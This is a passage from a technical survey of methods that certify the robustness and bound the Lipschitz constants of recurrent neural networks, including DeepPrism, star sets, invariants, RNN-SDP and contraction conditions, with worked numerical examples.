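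The same linear function also gives a bound for the summed Euclidean distance. The ball of radius ε in this distance lies inside the per-step ball, so the lines remain valid. The increase is now ε times the Euclidean norm of all the coefficients together. In the example, the increase is 0.110 instead of 0.163.

The lines at each step depend on l and u, which the verifier must compute first. It works forwards through the sequence and substitutes back to the inputs from every step, so the number of substitutions grows with the square of the sequence length. It then compares the lower bound on the correct class's score with the upper bound on each other score. Because the lines also depend on ε, no formula gives the largest radius that passes, so Ko and colleagues find it by binary search.

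Substitution removes the error in the examples above. The difference u − v becomes x − x = 0, and for the rotating pair of units the bounds stay within 0.14 of the centre at every step.

Linear bounds can be looser than interval bounds. The lower bound in the ReLU example is 0.298·x_1 + 0.332·x_2 + x_3, which can fall to 0.020. Interval bounds give the true minimum of 0.1 because they keep h_2 from going negative. The lower line for h_2 drops below zero when y_2 is negative, which allows values h_2 can never take. A flat lower line at zero would have given 0.1. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line, and the best one depends on the network and the input. α,β-CROWN, the winning tool in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, therefore tunes its bounds by gradient ascent.

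### Planes around each gate

The LSTM's gates create three products per coordinate at each step, each of the form σ(v)·z or σ(v)·tanh(z). Each product depends on two variables, so Ko and colleagues bound it above and below with planes of the form αv + βz + γ.

Planes are much tighter than constant bounds. Suppose a gate p lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and scales a value z between −1 and 1. The best constant bounds on p·z are −0.6 and 0.6, which leave a gap of 1.2. With planes,

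```
0.5z − 0.1  ≤  p·z  ≤  0.5z + 0.1
```

and the gap is only 0.2. It is proportional to the width of p's range times the width of z's range, so halving both cuts it to a quarter. The planes also keep the dependence on z, which the verifier needs in order to continue the substitution. It first replaces the output gate's product by planes, which leaves a linear function of the cell state. It then does the same with the two products inside the cell state, and what remains is linear in the current input, the previous hidden state and the previous cell state.

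POPQORN finds its planes by gradient descent, which is slow. Using 16 graphics processors, Ko and colleagues needed about four hours to certify 1,000 inputs for LSTMs that read 4 frames, and a day for LSTMs that read 14.

*Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the methods that followed. Cert-RNN (Du and colleagues, 2021) uses tangents to tighten the lines around sigmoid and tanh, and bounds the products case by case. Prover (Ryou and colleagues, 2021) uses linear programming to find bounding planes. It samples points on the surface of the product and picks the plane that stays on one side of all of them at the smallest total vertical distance. The plane may cut the surface between sampled points, so Prover checks for this and shifts the plane if necessary. RNN-Guard (Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is a defence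 against attacks that change many frames at once. It bounds the reachable states with a refinement of zonotopes, which describe each value as a centre plus a weighted sum of shared noise terms between −1 and 1.

### DeepPrism

Lin and colleagues' own verifier, DeepPrism, looks at the block between the two planes, a rectangular prism with a slanted top and bottom. It chooses the planes by minimizing

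```
0.674 × height  +  0.326 × tilt
```

The height is the gap between the planes at the centre of the rectangle, and it is proportional to the volume of the block. The tilt is the sum of the distances that each plane's four corners lie above or below its centre, and it is a proxy for the surface area. Lin and colleagues found the weight 0.674 by trying values between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.001 and keeping the one with the best average margin.

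For the product p·z, the tilt decides between two upper planes. Like 0.5z + 0.1, the plane 0.6z − p + 0.6 lies above p·z, because its difference from the product is (0.6 − p)(z + 1), which is never negative. Both planes have height 0.1 at the centre, where p = 0.5 and z = 0, so they are equally good by volume. But the steeper plane rises to 0.8 at one corner, while the flatter one never exceeds 0.6, the true maximum of the product. Their tilts are 2.4 and 2.0 respectively, so DeepPrism selects the flatter plane.

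Lin and colleagues criticize Prover for choosing the upper and lower planes independently, but doing so would give the same result under their own objective. That objective is a sum of one term for each plane, and no constraint connects the two. They also note that Prover's average distance approaches the height at the centre as the number of sampled points grows. DeepPrism's advantage therefore probably comes mostly from the tilt and the removal of sampling noise from the objective.

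They tested the verifiers on LSTMs that classify handwritten digits from MNIST, reading each image as a sequence of several frames. For each network they drew 100 test images, skipped those it misclassified, and counted how many of the rest each verifier certified within 120 seconds. Every pixel could change by up to 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about three of the 256 grey levels.

| Frames | Hidden units | Layers | RNN-Guard | Prover | DeepPrism |
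|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 40% | 45% | 83% |
| 4 | 32 | 2 | 25% | 49% | 68% |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 20% | 25% | 59% |
| 4 | 64 | 1 | 53% | 81% | 88% |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 62% | 86% | 93% |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 7% | 14% | 53% |

DeepPrism took about 20% longer than Prover on the first network. Its lead is largest on the narrow networks and shrinks to seven points at 64 and 128 units.

All three verifiers certify more images as the networks get wider. Ko and colleagues saw the same pattern in 2019, and in their experiments the smallest successful attacks also got larger with width. That suggests the wider networks were more robust, not just easier to verify.

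On speech, DeepPrism certifies only slightly more inputs than Prover. With a disturbance of −90 decibels, it certified 88% of spoken digits, against 86% for Prover and 27% for RNN-Guard. On a harder set of 35 spoken commands, the rates were 46%, 44% and 20% at −100 decibels, an amplitude ratio of 1 to 100,000, and 3%, 3% and 0% at −80 decibels. The proofs for speech also cover the preprocessing that turns the sound wave into frequency features, so squares and logarithms also need bounds.

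At a radius of 0.05, DeepPrism certified 84% of film reviews and Prover certified 77%. The disturbance in this test moves the vectors that represent the words. Most points near a word's vector do not correspond to any word, so a large certified radius does not by itself show that replacing a word is safe.

A verifier can also combine several planes, because any weighted average of planes that lie below the surface on the whole rectangle also lies below it. Prover and DeepPrism both have a version that divides the rectangle into parts, computes a plane for each part, and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to get the best final margin. For the two-layer network with 32 units, at a radius of 0.014, DeepPrism certified 54% of images with one division into two rectangles and 96% with sixteen, in about twice the time. If both runs used the same 100 images, at least 42 of them were robust but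 were not certified with the coarser division. Lin and colleagues found little difference between Prover's and DeepPrism's ways of choosing planes when several are combined.

### Splitting a unit at zero

When the interval bounding a ReLU's input crosses zero, a verifier can treat the negative and positive parts as two cases. The ReLU is exactly linear in each case, and the network is robust if the verifier proves robustness in both.

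Suppose we want to prove that the output of the small network with the inputs (0.5, −0.5, 0.2) stays above 0.05. The parallel lines gave a lower bound of 0.020, which is too low to prove this, so we split at y_2 = 0. In the negative case h_2 is 0, so the output equals x_3, which is at least 0.1. In the positive case h_2 equals y_2, which is at least 0, so the output is again at least 0.1. The two cases together prove the claim.

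The positive case only works if the verifier enforces the constraint that y_2 is at least 0. If it replaces y_2 by 0.9·x_1 + x_2 and minimizes over the whole ball, it gets −0.116, which is worse than before the split. This is why α,β-CROWN includes the conditions from its splits in the substitution.

Each further split can double the number of cases, so splitting every uncertain unit soon becomes impractical. In *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, Lin and Hong (2026) split only a few units. They rank the units whose intervals cross zero by an estimate of how much each contributes to the score of the right class, and keep the top five. They split these in order of time, because an early split also tightens the intervals at all later steps. Five splits give up to 32 cases. For tanh, which has no kink at zero, they choose the split point that leaves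 the smallest area between the upper and lower lines.

They tested this on the first 50 samples of each data set, with a limit on the Euclidean size of the disturbance at each step. For each sample they raised the radius from 0.005 to 0.1 in steps of 0.001 until the linear bounds failed, and then checked whether splitting could produce a proof at that radius. The first task was to classify CIFAR10 images, small colour photographs, fed in as sequences:

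| Network (CIFAR10) | Failed proofs | Recovered by splitting |
|---|---|---|
| 8 steps, 16 ReLU units | 43 | 24 |
| 8 steps, 128 ReLU units | 50 | 25 |
| 32 steps, 16 ReLU units | 50 | 18 |
| 32 steps, 128 ReLU units | 50 | 4 |

A recovered proof extends the certified radius by at least 0.001, but the experiment did not measure the full extension. The table therefore shows how often splitting helps at all, not how many more images can be certified at a useful radius. The largest network has 32 × 128 = 4,096 hidden values, so it is not surprising that five splits rarely help.

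Lin and Hong found the same decline with pen strokes. For networks with 16 ReLU units, splitting recovered 20 of 50 proofs at 30 steps but only 5 at 45 steps. For LSTMs with 8 units reading MNIST digits, it recovered 38 of 49 proofs at two steps and 15 of 50 at seven. Each extra step adds several gates that all need approximating.

### Star sets

Tran, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability*, take splitting to its end and compute the reachable states exactly. They describe the states by a star set, which consists of a centre, a list of direction vectors, and linear constraints on how far one may go in each direction. For the small network with the inputs (1, −0.5, 0.2) and radius 0.1, let α_1, α_2 and α_3 be numbers between −1 and 1. Then

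```
h_1 = 1    + 0.1·α_1
h_2 = 0.4  + 0.09·α_1  + 0.1·α_2
h_3 = 0.56 + 0.081·α_1 + 0.09·α_2 + 0.1·α_3
```

The last line ranges over 0.56 ± 0.271, which is again [0.289, 0.831]. A star set keeps correlations between units because they can share the same α. Multiplying the states by a matrix changes only the centre and the directions, and adding a new input appends new directions, so both operations are exact and take little compute.

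A ReLU whose input can be either negative or positive splits the star in two. With 0.5 as the first input, y_2 is −0.05 + 0.09·α_1 + 0.1·α_2. One star sets h_2 to this value and adds the constraint 0.09·α_1 + 0.1·α_2 ≥ 0.05. The other covers the opposite case and sets h_2 to 0. Linear programming then finds the lowest and highest outputs in each star. Because the method computes every reachable output and no others, it is sound and complete for ReLU networks in exact arithmetic.

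The number of stars can reach 2^(Tn+p) after T steps, one for every on-off pattern of the units, where n is the number of hidden units and p is the number of outputs that also pass through a ReLU. With ten hidden units and ten steps, the limit is already about 10^30. In practice, many units never cross zero, and a quick estimate of a unit's range often shows this without solving a linear program. Tran and colleagues also present a faster version that over-approximates the reachable states. They report that the exact version was 10 times faster than RNSVerify, an earlier tool based on unrolling, and that the approximate version was 100 to 5,000 times faster than earlier tools.

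Their method doesn't build an unrolled network, but its linear programs still grow with every step of the sequence, even when the number of stars doesn't. Each step adds directions for the new input and constraints for the splits.

### Invariants

*Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) avoids unrolling in a different way, with invariants, which programmers use to reason about loops. An invariant is a statement that holds at the start and stays true after every step. If a verifier can find one that bounds the hidden state, it needs to examine only a single step of the network.

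Their running example is the small network with a = 1. The inputs lie between −3 and 3, there are five steps, and the question is whether the output can reach 16. Let m be the stored state before step t. The invariant is m ≤ 3(t − 1). It holds at t = 1, where m is 0. If it holds at step t, the new state is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t, so it also holds at step t + 1. The verifier builds a feed-forward network with three inputs, x, m and t, and checks whether the output can reach 16 when t lies between 1 and 5 and the invariant holds. The output is at most 3t, which is at most 15, so it cannot reach 16.

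This network has only one more neuron than the original, regardless of the number of steps, whereas unrolling would have needed five copies. With a = 0.9 and inputs of at most 1, there is also an invariant that doesn't depend on t. If the state is at most 10, the next state is at most 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10, so the bound holds for sequences of any length.

Finding a good invariant is the hard part, and no algorithm can always do it. Jacoby and colleagues restrict the search to formulas of a fixed form. Their tool generates a candidate and uses a feed-forward verifier to check whether it is an invariant. If it isn't, the tool weakens it. If it is, the tool tries to prove the property with it, and strengthens it if the proof fails. On networks that recognize speakers, this method was orders of magnitude faster than unrolling.

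The invariants bound each stored value by its own interval, so they lose correlations just as interval propagation does. If units u and v both copy x, for example, the invariants cannot express that u − v is 0. The simplest form of the method also assumes the same input limits at every step, which suits a sensor with a fixed range better than a ball around a sequence that rises and falls. Jacoby and colleagues describe an extension that relaxes this assumption. They worked with plain ReLU networks and left LSTMs and GRUs for future work.

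### Recurrent networks in the 2026 competition

Most verification research concerns feed-forward networks, and its main public test is an annual competition. In July 2026, Ladner and colleagues compared 13 tools on 30 benchmarks with 3,618 verification tasks. None of the network types they list is recurrent. Four benchmarks in the smaller of the two tracks have no description and could include a recurrent layer, but the competition published no results specifically for recurrent networks.

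Several benchmarks involve data that an RNN could process. One instead uses convolutional networks to predict the remaining life of aircraft parts from a window of sensor readings. Another uses a language model to turn each sentence into a single vector of 30 numbers, which a small feed-forward network then classifies.

α,β-CROWN won both tracks and solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main one, about 94%. It combines linear bounds with splitting, and its developers list recurrent networks among the types it supports, as do those of PyRAT, which came third in both tracks, and NNV, which includes Tran and colleagues' star sets. Second place went to Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding tool. The competition's largest network has 138 million parameters, though some of the tasks on it change only a single pixel. These results show what the underlying methods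 can do on feed-forward networks. They do not show how well the tools would handle an LSTM over many steps, where the errors from one step feed into the next.

### How size and length limit the proofs

Approximation errors build up the same way input disturbances do. If each step adds an error of g to the bounds and the network multiplies existing errors by 0.9 per step, the total never exceeds 10g. With a factor of 1.1, the total reaches about 1,160g after 50 steps. Wider intervals also increase g, because they produce larger gaps between the lines, so the bounds can deteriorate even faster.

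The MNIST results show the effect of length. When images were cut into seven frames instead of four, DeepPrism's certification rate fell from 83% to 53% and Prover's from 45% to 14%, even though the set of disturbed images was no larger, since each pixel could still change by at most 0.012. Part of the drop may have occurred because the seven-frame network is a different network and may be less robust. But if both verifiers used the same images, at least 39 of those that Prover could not certify with seven frames were robust.

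In the MNIST experiments, the share of inputs certified as robust rose with the number of hidden units, because the wider networks had larger margins to begin with. But width hurts methods that split uncertain units, because a fixed number of splits covers a smaller fraction of them.

Linear-bound and star-set methods need a new proof for every sequence, whereas semidefinite programming can bound a global Lipschitz constant once for the whole network. Jacoby and colleagues note that real applications can run for hundreds of steps. The longest sequences in Lin and Hong's tests had 45 steps, and on those, splitting recovered at most 16 of 50 failed proofs.

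## Bounding the Lipschitz constant over a fixed sequence length

A Lipschitz constant holds for every input sequence of a given length, so one calculation can replace a separate proof for each sequence. Finding the exact constant is NP-hard in general, so most methods compute an upper bound. The small network's exact constant, however, follows from a short formula.

### The exact constants of the small network

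The network is steepest when every state is positive, and the output's slope with respect to x_t is then a^(T−t). Under the per-step maximum, L is the sum of these slopes. Under the summed Euclidean distance, the worst disturbance changes each reading in proportion to its slope, so L is the square root of the sum of the squared slopes.

| a | Steps T | L, per-step maximum | L, summed Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|
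| 0.9 | 3 | 2.71 | 1.57 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 9.95 | 2.29 |
| 1.1 | 3 | 3.31 | 1.92 |
| 1.1 | 50 | 1,164 | 256 |

With a = 1.1, an error of 0.01 in each of 50 readings can move the output by 11.6.

### Multiplying norms

For a network with many units, the simplest upper bound uses the spectral norm ‖W‖ of each weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Let Δ denote the difference between two runs of the network. Neither ReLU nor tanh has a slope above 1, so

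```
‖Δh_t‖ ≤ ‖W_h‖·‖Δh_{t-1}‖ + ‖W_x‖·‖Δx_t‖
```

Applying this T times from the same starting state, with w = ‖W_h‖, gives

```
per-step maximum     L ≤ ‖W_out‖·‖W_x‖·(1 + w + … + w^{T-1})
summed Euclidean     L ≤ ‖W_out‖·‖W_x‖·√(1 + w² + … + w^{2(T-1)})
```

For the small network, both bounds are exact. With several units they can be far too high, because they assume that every matrix stretches the disturbance as much as it can at every step. Consider a network with two hidden units and output u_T:

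```
v_t = ReLU(x_t)
u_t = ReLU(2·v_{t-1})
```

The output is 2·ReLU(x_{T−1}), so L is 2 for any length of at least two steps. But ‖W_h‖ is also 2, and for ten steps the per-step bound is 1 + 2 + … + 512 = 1,023. The bound is much larger than L because it doubles the disturbance at every step, while the network doubles it once and then discards it.

*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026), which studies linear recurrences, claims that certification becomes vacuous for long sequences, whatever the method, once the norm of the recurrent matrix reaches 1. But a norm of 1 or more permits unlimited growth without causing it. In the example above, the norm is 2 and no disturbance lasts beyond the second step, so the claim doesn't hold for every linear recurrence.

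Changing the units of the hidden state can tighten the bound without changing the function. If the network stores 4v instead of v, then ‖W_x‖ rises to 4 and ‖W_h‖ falls to 0.5, and the bound drops from 1,023 to just under 8. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, tested this kind of rescaling on a three-layer feed-forward network for handwritten digits. Rescaling lowered the product of norms from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds, while a method based on semidefinite programming reached a bound of 17.88 in almost five minutes. They also cite earlier work on other networks in which the product of norms was too high by factors from 100 to over 10^20.

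Gated networks need an extra term, because a disturbance changes the gate as well as the values it scales. For two runs A and B of a GRU,

```
Δh_t = f_A ∘ Δh_{t-1} + (1 − f_A) ∘ Δg + Δf ∘ (h_B − g_B)
```

where f is the forget gate, g the candidate and h_B the previous state of run B. *Stability properties of Minimal Gated Unit neural networks* (2026) splits the products in a similar way for a simpler unit with a single gate. *Cold-Start Forecasting of New Product Life-Cycles via Conditional Diffusion Models* (2026) bounds the slopes of a GRU using the norms of its weights and the ranges of its gates, and calls the result "conservative but transparent".

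These bounds are conservative partly because they treat a gate's value and its slope separately. For example, a GRU might have one unit, with a forget gate f that stays between 0.1 and 0.9 and has a recurrent weight of 1, and a candidate g that depends only on the input. The gate is at most 0.9, the sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, and the state h exceeds g by at most 2, so the separate bounds allow a disturbance in the state to grow by a factor of 0.9 + 2/4 = 1.4 per step. But the slope is f(1 − f), which is 0.09 when the gate is at 0.9, so the gate and its slope can't both be at their maximum. Bounding them together gives a factor of 1.125, the maximum of f + 2f(1 − f). Over 20 steps, the separate bounds allow growth by a factor of about 837, and the joint bound allows about 10.5.

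### RNN-SDP

Hamelbeck and Schiffer treat all steps together instead of multiplying a separate worst case for each. Their method, RNN-SDP, adapts LipSDP, a 2019 method for feed-forward networks, to the plain RNN. It first stacks all inputs and all hidden states, including the starting state, into one long vector z. Then it writes the Lipschitz condition for the last output of an N-step run in squared form, with ρ = L²:

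```
‖Δy_N‖² − ρ·(‖Δx_1‖² + … + ‖Δx_N‖² + ‖Δh_0‖²) ≤ 0
```

Since y_N is a linear function of h_N, the left side is a quadratic form ΔzᵀMΔz, where the matrix M depends on W_out and ρ. The inequality can't hold for every Δz, because the left side would be positive if only h_N changed and the inputs stayed the same. The program has to include the fact that the network's inputs and starting state determine h_N, which makes such a change impossible.

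RNN-SDP includes it through the slope limits of the activation function. Let v be the value that enters a unit at some step and h the value that comes out. For ReLU and tanh, the ratio Δh/Δv is always between 0 and 1, which gives

```
Δh·(Δv − Δh) ≥ 0
```

There is one such inequality for every unit at every step. The method multiplies each inequality by 2λ, with a separate non-negative λ for each, and adds them up. The sum is another quadratic form, ΔzᵀQΔz, which is never negative for any two runs of the network. If M + Q has no positive eigenvalue, then ΔzᵀMΔz is at most −ΔzᵀQΔz, and therefore at most zero, for any two runs, which proves the Lipschitz condition.

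A solver then looks for the smallest ρ, along with multipliers, such that M + Q has no positive eigenvalue. This is a semidefinite program, a convex problem in which the entries of a matrix depend linearly on the unknowns. The upper bound on the Lipschitz constant is √ρ. Because solvers round numbers, a strict proof must also check that the eigenvalue condition holds for the values they return.

One step of the small network is enough to do this by hand. With a = 0.9, the value entering ReLU changes by Δv = 0.9·Δh_0 + Δx_1. Setting λ = 1 gives

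```
Δh_1² + 2·Δh_1·(Δv − Δh_1)  =  Δv² − (Δv − Δh_1)²
                             ≤  Δv²
                             ≤  (0.9² + 1²)·(Δh_0² + Δx_1²)
```

So ρ = 1.81 works and L is at most 1.35. This bound is exact because the two sides are equal when the state is positive and the disturbance points in the worst direction. With a suitable multiplier for each step, the program gives the exact constant for the small network at every sequence length.

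### Why the starting state is an input

The constants in the first table assume that the network always starts from h_0 = 0. Hamelbeck and Schiffer count h_0 as an input because a controller that plans ahead repeatedly restarts its model from an estimate of the current state, and each estimate contains an error. The effect of that error fades during a long run, but a model that restarts every few steps doesn't run long enough for this to happen.

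Counting h_0 as an input can only raise the constant. For three steps of the small network with a = 0.9, it raises L from 1.57 to 1.73 under the summed Euclidean distance. The distance then gives an error of 0.1 in a hidden unit the same weight as an error of 0.1 in a reading, which may not suit the application. The user can correct for this by rescaling either the hidden units or the readings before solving the program.

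### One program for each length

The program for N steps bounds only the last output. To cover the whole run, Hamelbeck and Schiffer solve one program for each length from 1 to N and take the largest result. This gives a Lipschitz bound for the summed Euclidean distance between input sequences and the largest distance between outputs at any step.

They could have bounded all the outputs together with a single program, but they argue that later inputs can then hide how sensitive earlier outputs are. In their example, the inputs change by 4 and 3 and the outputs by 5 and 0. The ratio for the whole sequence is 5/5 = 1, although the first output moved 1.25 times as far as the first input. But this is only one disturbance, and a Lipschitz constant must hold for all of them. If only the first input changes, by 4, the first output still changes by 5, so the ratio for the whole sequence is at least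 5/4. The same reasoning applies to every output, so the constant for the whole sequence is never below the constant for any single output.

The better reason for separate programs is that the combined constant can be needlessly large as a bound for a single output. With a = 0.9, three steps and a fixed initial state, the constant is 2.06 for the small network's three states together and 1.57 for the last state alone.

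The programs get large as N grows. A network with three inputs and 32 hidden units has 3,200 multipliers over 100 steps, and M + Q has 3,532 rows. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) splits the program for a feed-forward network into a series of small ones, so computation grows only linearly with depth. The paper tests only feed-forward networks, but the same idea should work for an unrolled RNN, because each slope inequality involves only two neighbouring states and one input.

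### The tank experiment

Hamelbeck and Schiffer tested RNN-SDP on 100 tanh networks that predict the water levels in three connected tanks from the inflows. They trained and validated the networks on 1,000 simulated sequences of 100 steps each. Training penalized spectral norms of W_h above 1 and continued until the norm was below 1, so the effect of old disturbances fades in all the networks. Networks trained without this condition could have looser bounds.

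For each length from 1 to 100, the upper bound was compared with lower bounds from two searches. For any pair of inputs, the distance between the outputs divided by the distance between the inputs is a lower bound on L. The first search tried ten million random pairs. The second started from five random pairs and used gradient ascent to increase the ratio, adjusting both the input and the disturbance.

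At length 1, the upper bound was less than 1% above the best lower bound. The gap widened with length and levelled off at about 30%. The exact constant lies between the two bounds, so the upper bound is at most about 30% too high on average. Hamelbeck and Schiffer attribute the gap mainly to the upper bound, though the search from five starting points may also have missed the worst disturbance.

The program allows tanh a slope of 1 at every unit and every step, but tanh has that slope only where its input is zero. The gap may be so small at length 1 because the search can choose the whole starting state, and so can bring every unit's input close to zero. At later steps the network computes the state itself, and three inflows usually can't bring all the units' inputs to zero at once.

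The constants fell over roughly the first ten steps and then stayed level, whereas those of the small network rise with length. The starting state explains the difference. If the small network's input weight is 0.2 instead of 1, and h_0 counts as an input, L is 0.92 at length 1, 0.55 at length 10 and 0.46 at length 100. Most of an error in the starting state remains after a short run, but it fades over a long one, leaving only the network's weak response to the readings.

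Hamelbeck and Schiffer also tried to tighten the bound by limiting the inputs to between −1 and 1, which limits the values entering each unit and so may narrow the range of slopes. For example, if the value entering a tanh unit stays between 0.5 and 1.5, the slope stays between 0.18 and 0.79. The bounds improved by only 1.1% on average, probably because the range of values entering most units still included zero, where the slope is 1. Hamelbeck and Schiffer concluded that such a small gain did not justify giving up a bound that holds for all inputs.

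### Why random sampling falls behind

Random sampling always gave a lower estimate than gradient search, and the difference grew with sequence length. In the worst case that gradient search found for 100 steps, the two input sequences were identical until near the end. Random noise changes the readings at all 100 steps, and most of those readings hardly affect the last output.

In the small network, if all states stay positive, only the direction of the disturbance matters, and a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly always far from the worst one. The best of ten million random directions typically gives about 98% of the true Euclidean constant for ten steps, but only about 50% for 100 steps. More samples help very little, because the chance of drawing a nearly worst direction shrinks exponentially with sequence length. Gradient search can instead turn the disturbance towards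 the worst direction.

### What slope limits miss

RNN-SDP uses only differences between runs, and the biases cancel out of these differences, so it cannot account for where a unit is steep. Kuang and colleagues show that changing only the biases of a ReLU or tanh network can raise the true Lipschitz constant from zero to a value proportional to the number of units, while a method that ignores biases must return the same bound for every choice of biases.

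Two tanh units that read the same number x for one step are enough to illustrate this. The table compares the bounds for four ways of combining the units.

| Output | Product of norms | RNN-SDP | Exact L |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh(x) + tanh(x) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| tanh(x) + tanh(x − 10) | 2 | 2 | about 1 |
| tanh(x) − tanh(x − 10) | 2 | 1 | about 1 |
| tanh(x) − tanh(x) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

RNN-SDP improves on the product of norms in the last two rows because it accounts for tanh never decreasing, which means the two slopes partly cancel when the units have opposite signs. The second row requires knowing that the units are steep in different places, and the fourth requires knowing that they are always equally steep.

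*Validated Computation of Lipschitz Constant of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Guo, Li and Farjudian, 2023) uses the gradient itself, which does depend on the biases. ReLU has no single slope at zero, so the method uses Clarke's generalized gradient, which at a kink is the set of all slopes between those on either side. For ReLU at zero, this is the interval from 0 to 1. The method computes intervals that contain every gradient in a region of inputs, and the largest gradient these intervals allow is an upper bound on L in that region. Bisecting the regions narrows the intervals and also locates the region where the network is least robust. On a bounded range of x, repeated bisection would bring the bound close to the exact value in all four rows of the table.

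The drawback is the number of regions. Halving the range of every reading once in a 50-step sequence with one reading per step gives 2^50 regions, or about 10^15, although a good search can discard many of them early. Hamelbeck and Schiffer consider the method especially valuable for short sequences with few inputs. They did not include it in the tank experiment, and it assumes a fixed starting state, so its constants are not directly comparable with theirs. Guo and colleagues tested it on plain RNNs and implemented it in interval arithmetic, which can also account for rounding errors in calculating the bound.

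Adding more inequalities to the semidefinite program can also tighten the bounds. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU*, derive inequalities that connect ReLU units at different steps and use them to bound the size of the output sequence relative to the size of the input sequence. This bound is weaker than a Lipschitz bound because it doesn't compare two arbitrary inputs.

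### Recurrent networks with a built-in bound

State-space models are easier to bound in one respect, because their recurrence is linear. *LipSSM* (Yoshino, Uchida and colleagues, 2026) builds a network from state-space layers, with ordinary activation functions between them, that satisfies a chosen Lipschitz bound whatever parameter values it learns. The bound applies to summed Euclidean distances between whole input sequences and between whole output sequences, and it assumes a starting state of zero.

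With the bound set to 1 and sequences of 32 steps, a gradient search found Lipschitz constants between 0.996 and 1.000. The search adjusted the network's parameters as well as its inputs, so the result shows that some networks of this design come very close to the bound, but not that every trained network does.

In a second experiment, the networks learned a system much like the small network, x_t = αx_{t−1} + u_t with output tanh(x_t), over 100 steps. Yoshino and colleagues set the bound to 10 for every α, which is about what the system needs at α = 0.9. After training, the measured constant was 6.0 for α = 0.9 and 1.1 for α = 0.1, so in the second case the guarantee is about nine times the measured sensitivity. A smaller bound would have fitted better, but choosing it requires knowing roughly how sensitive the system is before training.

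Mamba, whose recurrence depends on the input, is harder to bound. *Mamba Sequence Modeling meets Model Predictive Control* (2026) lists some obstacles and outlines how to derive a local Lipschitz bound. One obstacle is that the exponential function in Mamba's update has a finite Lipschitz constant only on a bounded range.

### When a local proof certifies more

A global constant must hold even where the network is steepest, however far that region is from the input being checked. In the small network with a = 0.9, the input (0.5, −0.7, 0.2) gives a second state of zero and an output of 0.2. If an alarm sounds at 0.35, dividing the distance to the alarm by the global constant gives a certified radius of 0.15/2.71, or about 0.055, under the per-step maximum. But the second state stays at zero as long as no reading moves by more than 0.13, so within that range only the last reading affects the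 output, and the local constant is 1. The true radius is about 0.138, and interval bounds around this input can prove it.

For the input (1, −0.5, 0.2), where all states are positive, using the global constant does not reduce the radius. If the alarm threshold is 0.271 above the output, both methods give a radius of 0.1.

Bounds for trained networks can be much larger than the sensitivity that attacks find. Humphries and Midgley (2026), in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*, trained two small Mamba models on one day of stock-market order data and bounded how far a disturbance can move the output of each block. Their global bounds, which hold for every input to a block, were between about 300,000 and 3 million times the largest sensitivity that gradient attacks could find. Their local bound, which holds for small disturbances around a particular input, was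 at most 12.7 times what the attacks found.

Both ratios may overstate how loose the bounds are, because the attacks may have missed the worst case. But both comparisons used the same attacks, so most of the difference between the ratios must come from the bounds. The global calculation takes the worst case separately at each stage of the block and ignores that the same input drives all the stages. In a test with random disturbances, the bound was 8.2 times the observed change early in one block, about 15,000 times after the recurrence, and more than 40 million times at the output.

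Several differences probably explain the contrast with the 30% gap for the tank networks. Those networks were plain RNNs trained to be stable, whereas a Mamba block multiplies several quantities that depend on the input. RNN-SDP also bounded all the steps of the tank networks in one program, while Humphries and Midgley bounded the stages of the Mamba block one after another.

Xu and Sivaranjani found that their local bounds for feed-forward networks approach the exact slope as the region shrinks. But Kuang and colleagues note that methods that propagate bounds through the network become uninformative in large regions. A global constant from RNN-SDP applies to regions of any radius.

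## Bounds that hold for sequences of any length

Each constant in the previous section covers one sequence length, but a network that monitors a machine may run for months. No algorithm can decide robustness for every network without a limit on length, so the usual methods test conditions that guarantee robustness at every length, though a robust network may fail them.

### Contraction

The simplest condition comes from multiplying norms. For a plain RNN with ReLU or tanh, that bound contains the sum 1 + r + … + r^(T−1), where r is the spectral norm of W_h. If r is below 1, the sum never exceeds 1/(1 − r). Two runs that start from the same state, with inputs that differ by at most ε at every step, therefore satisfy

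```
‖Δh_t‖ ≤ ‖W_x‖·ε / (1 − r)     at every step t
```

If the runs start from different states, the bound gains a term r^t·‖Δh_0‖, which shrinks toward zero as t grows. In the small network with a = 0.9, a starting difference of 1 falls below 0.01 after 44 steps.

For that network, the limits are the two found earlier. Under the per-step maximum, the limit is 10ε, which is ε times the sum of the multipliers 1, 0.9, 0.81, …. Under the summed Euclidean distance, it is ε times the square root of the sum of their squares, which is ε/√(1 − 0.81), or about 2.29ε. With r in place of 0.9, the first limit is √((1 + r)/(1 − r)) times the second, a factor of about 4.4 for r = 0.9 and 14 for r = 0.99.

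Measuring the outputs over the whole run brings the Euclidean limit back up to 10. If every reading rises by 0.01 for T steps, the inputs are 0.01·√T apart. After a while each output is nearly 0.1 higher, so over a long run the outputs are almost 0.1·√T apart.

| Distance on inputs | Distance on outputs | Limit for a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Per-step maximum | Last output | 10 |
| Summed Euclidean | Last output | 2.29 |
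| Summed Euclidean | Summed Euclidean | 10 |

The condition r < 1 is stricter than necessary. The two-unit network from the previous section has a recurrent norm of 2 but forgets its starting state after two steps. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, use a definition that includes it. A network is contracting if, for some K and some α below 1, any two runs a and b with the same inputs satisfy

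```
‖h_t^a − h_t^b‖ ≤ K·α^t·‖h_0^a − h_0^b‖
```

The constant K allows a difference to grow for a while before it fades. The two-unit network qualifies with K = 4 and α = 0.5.

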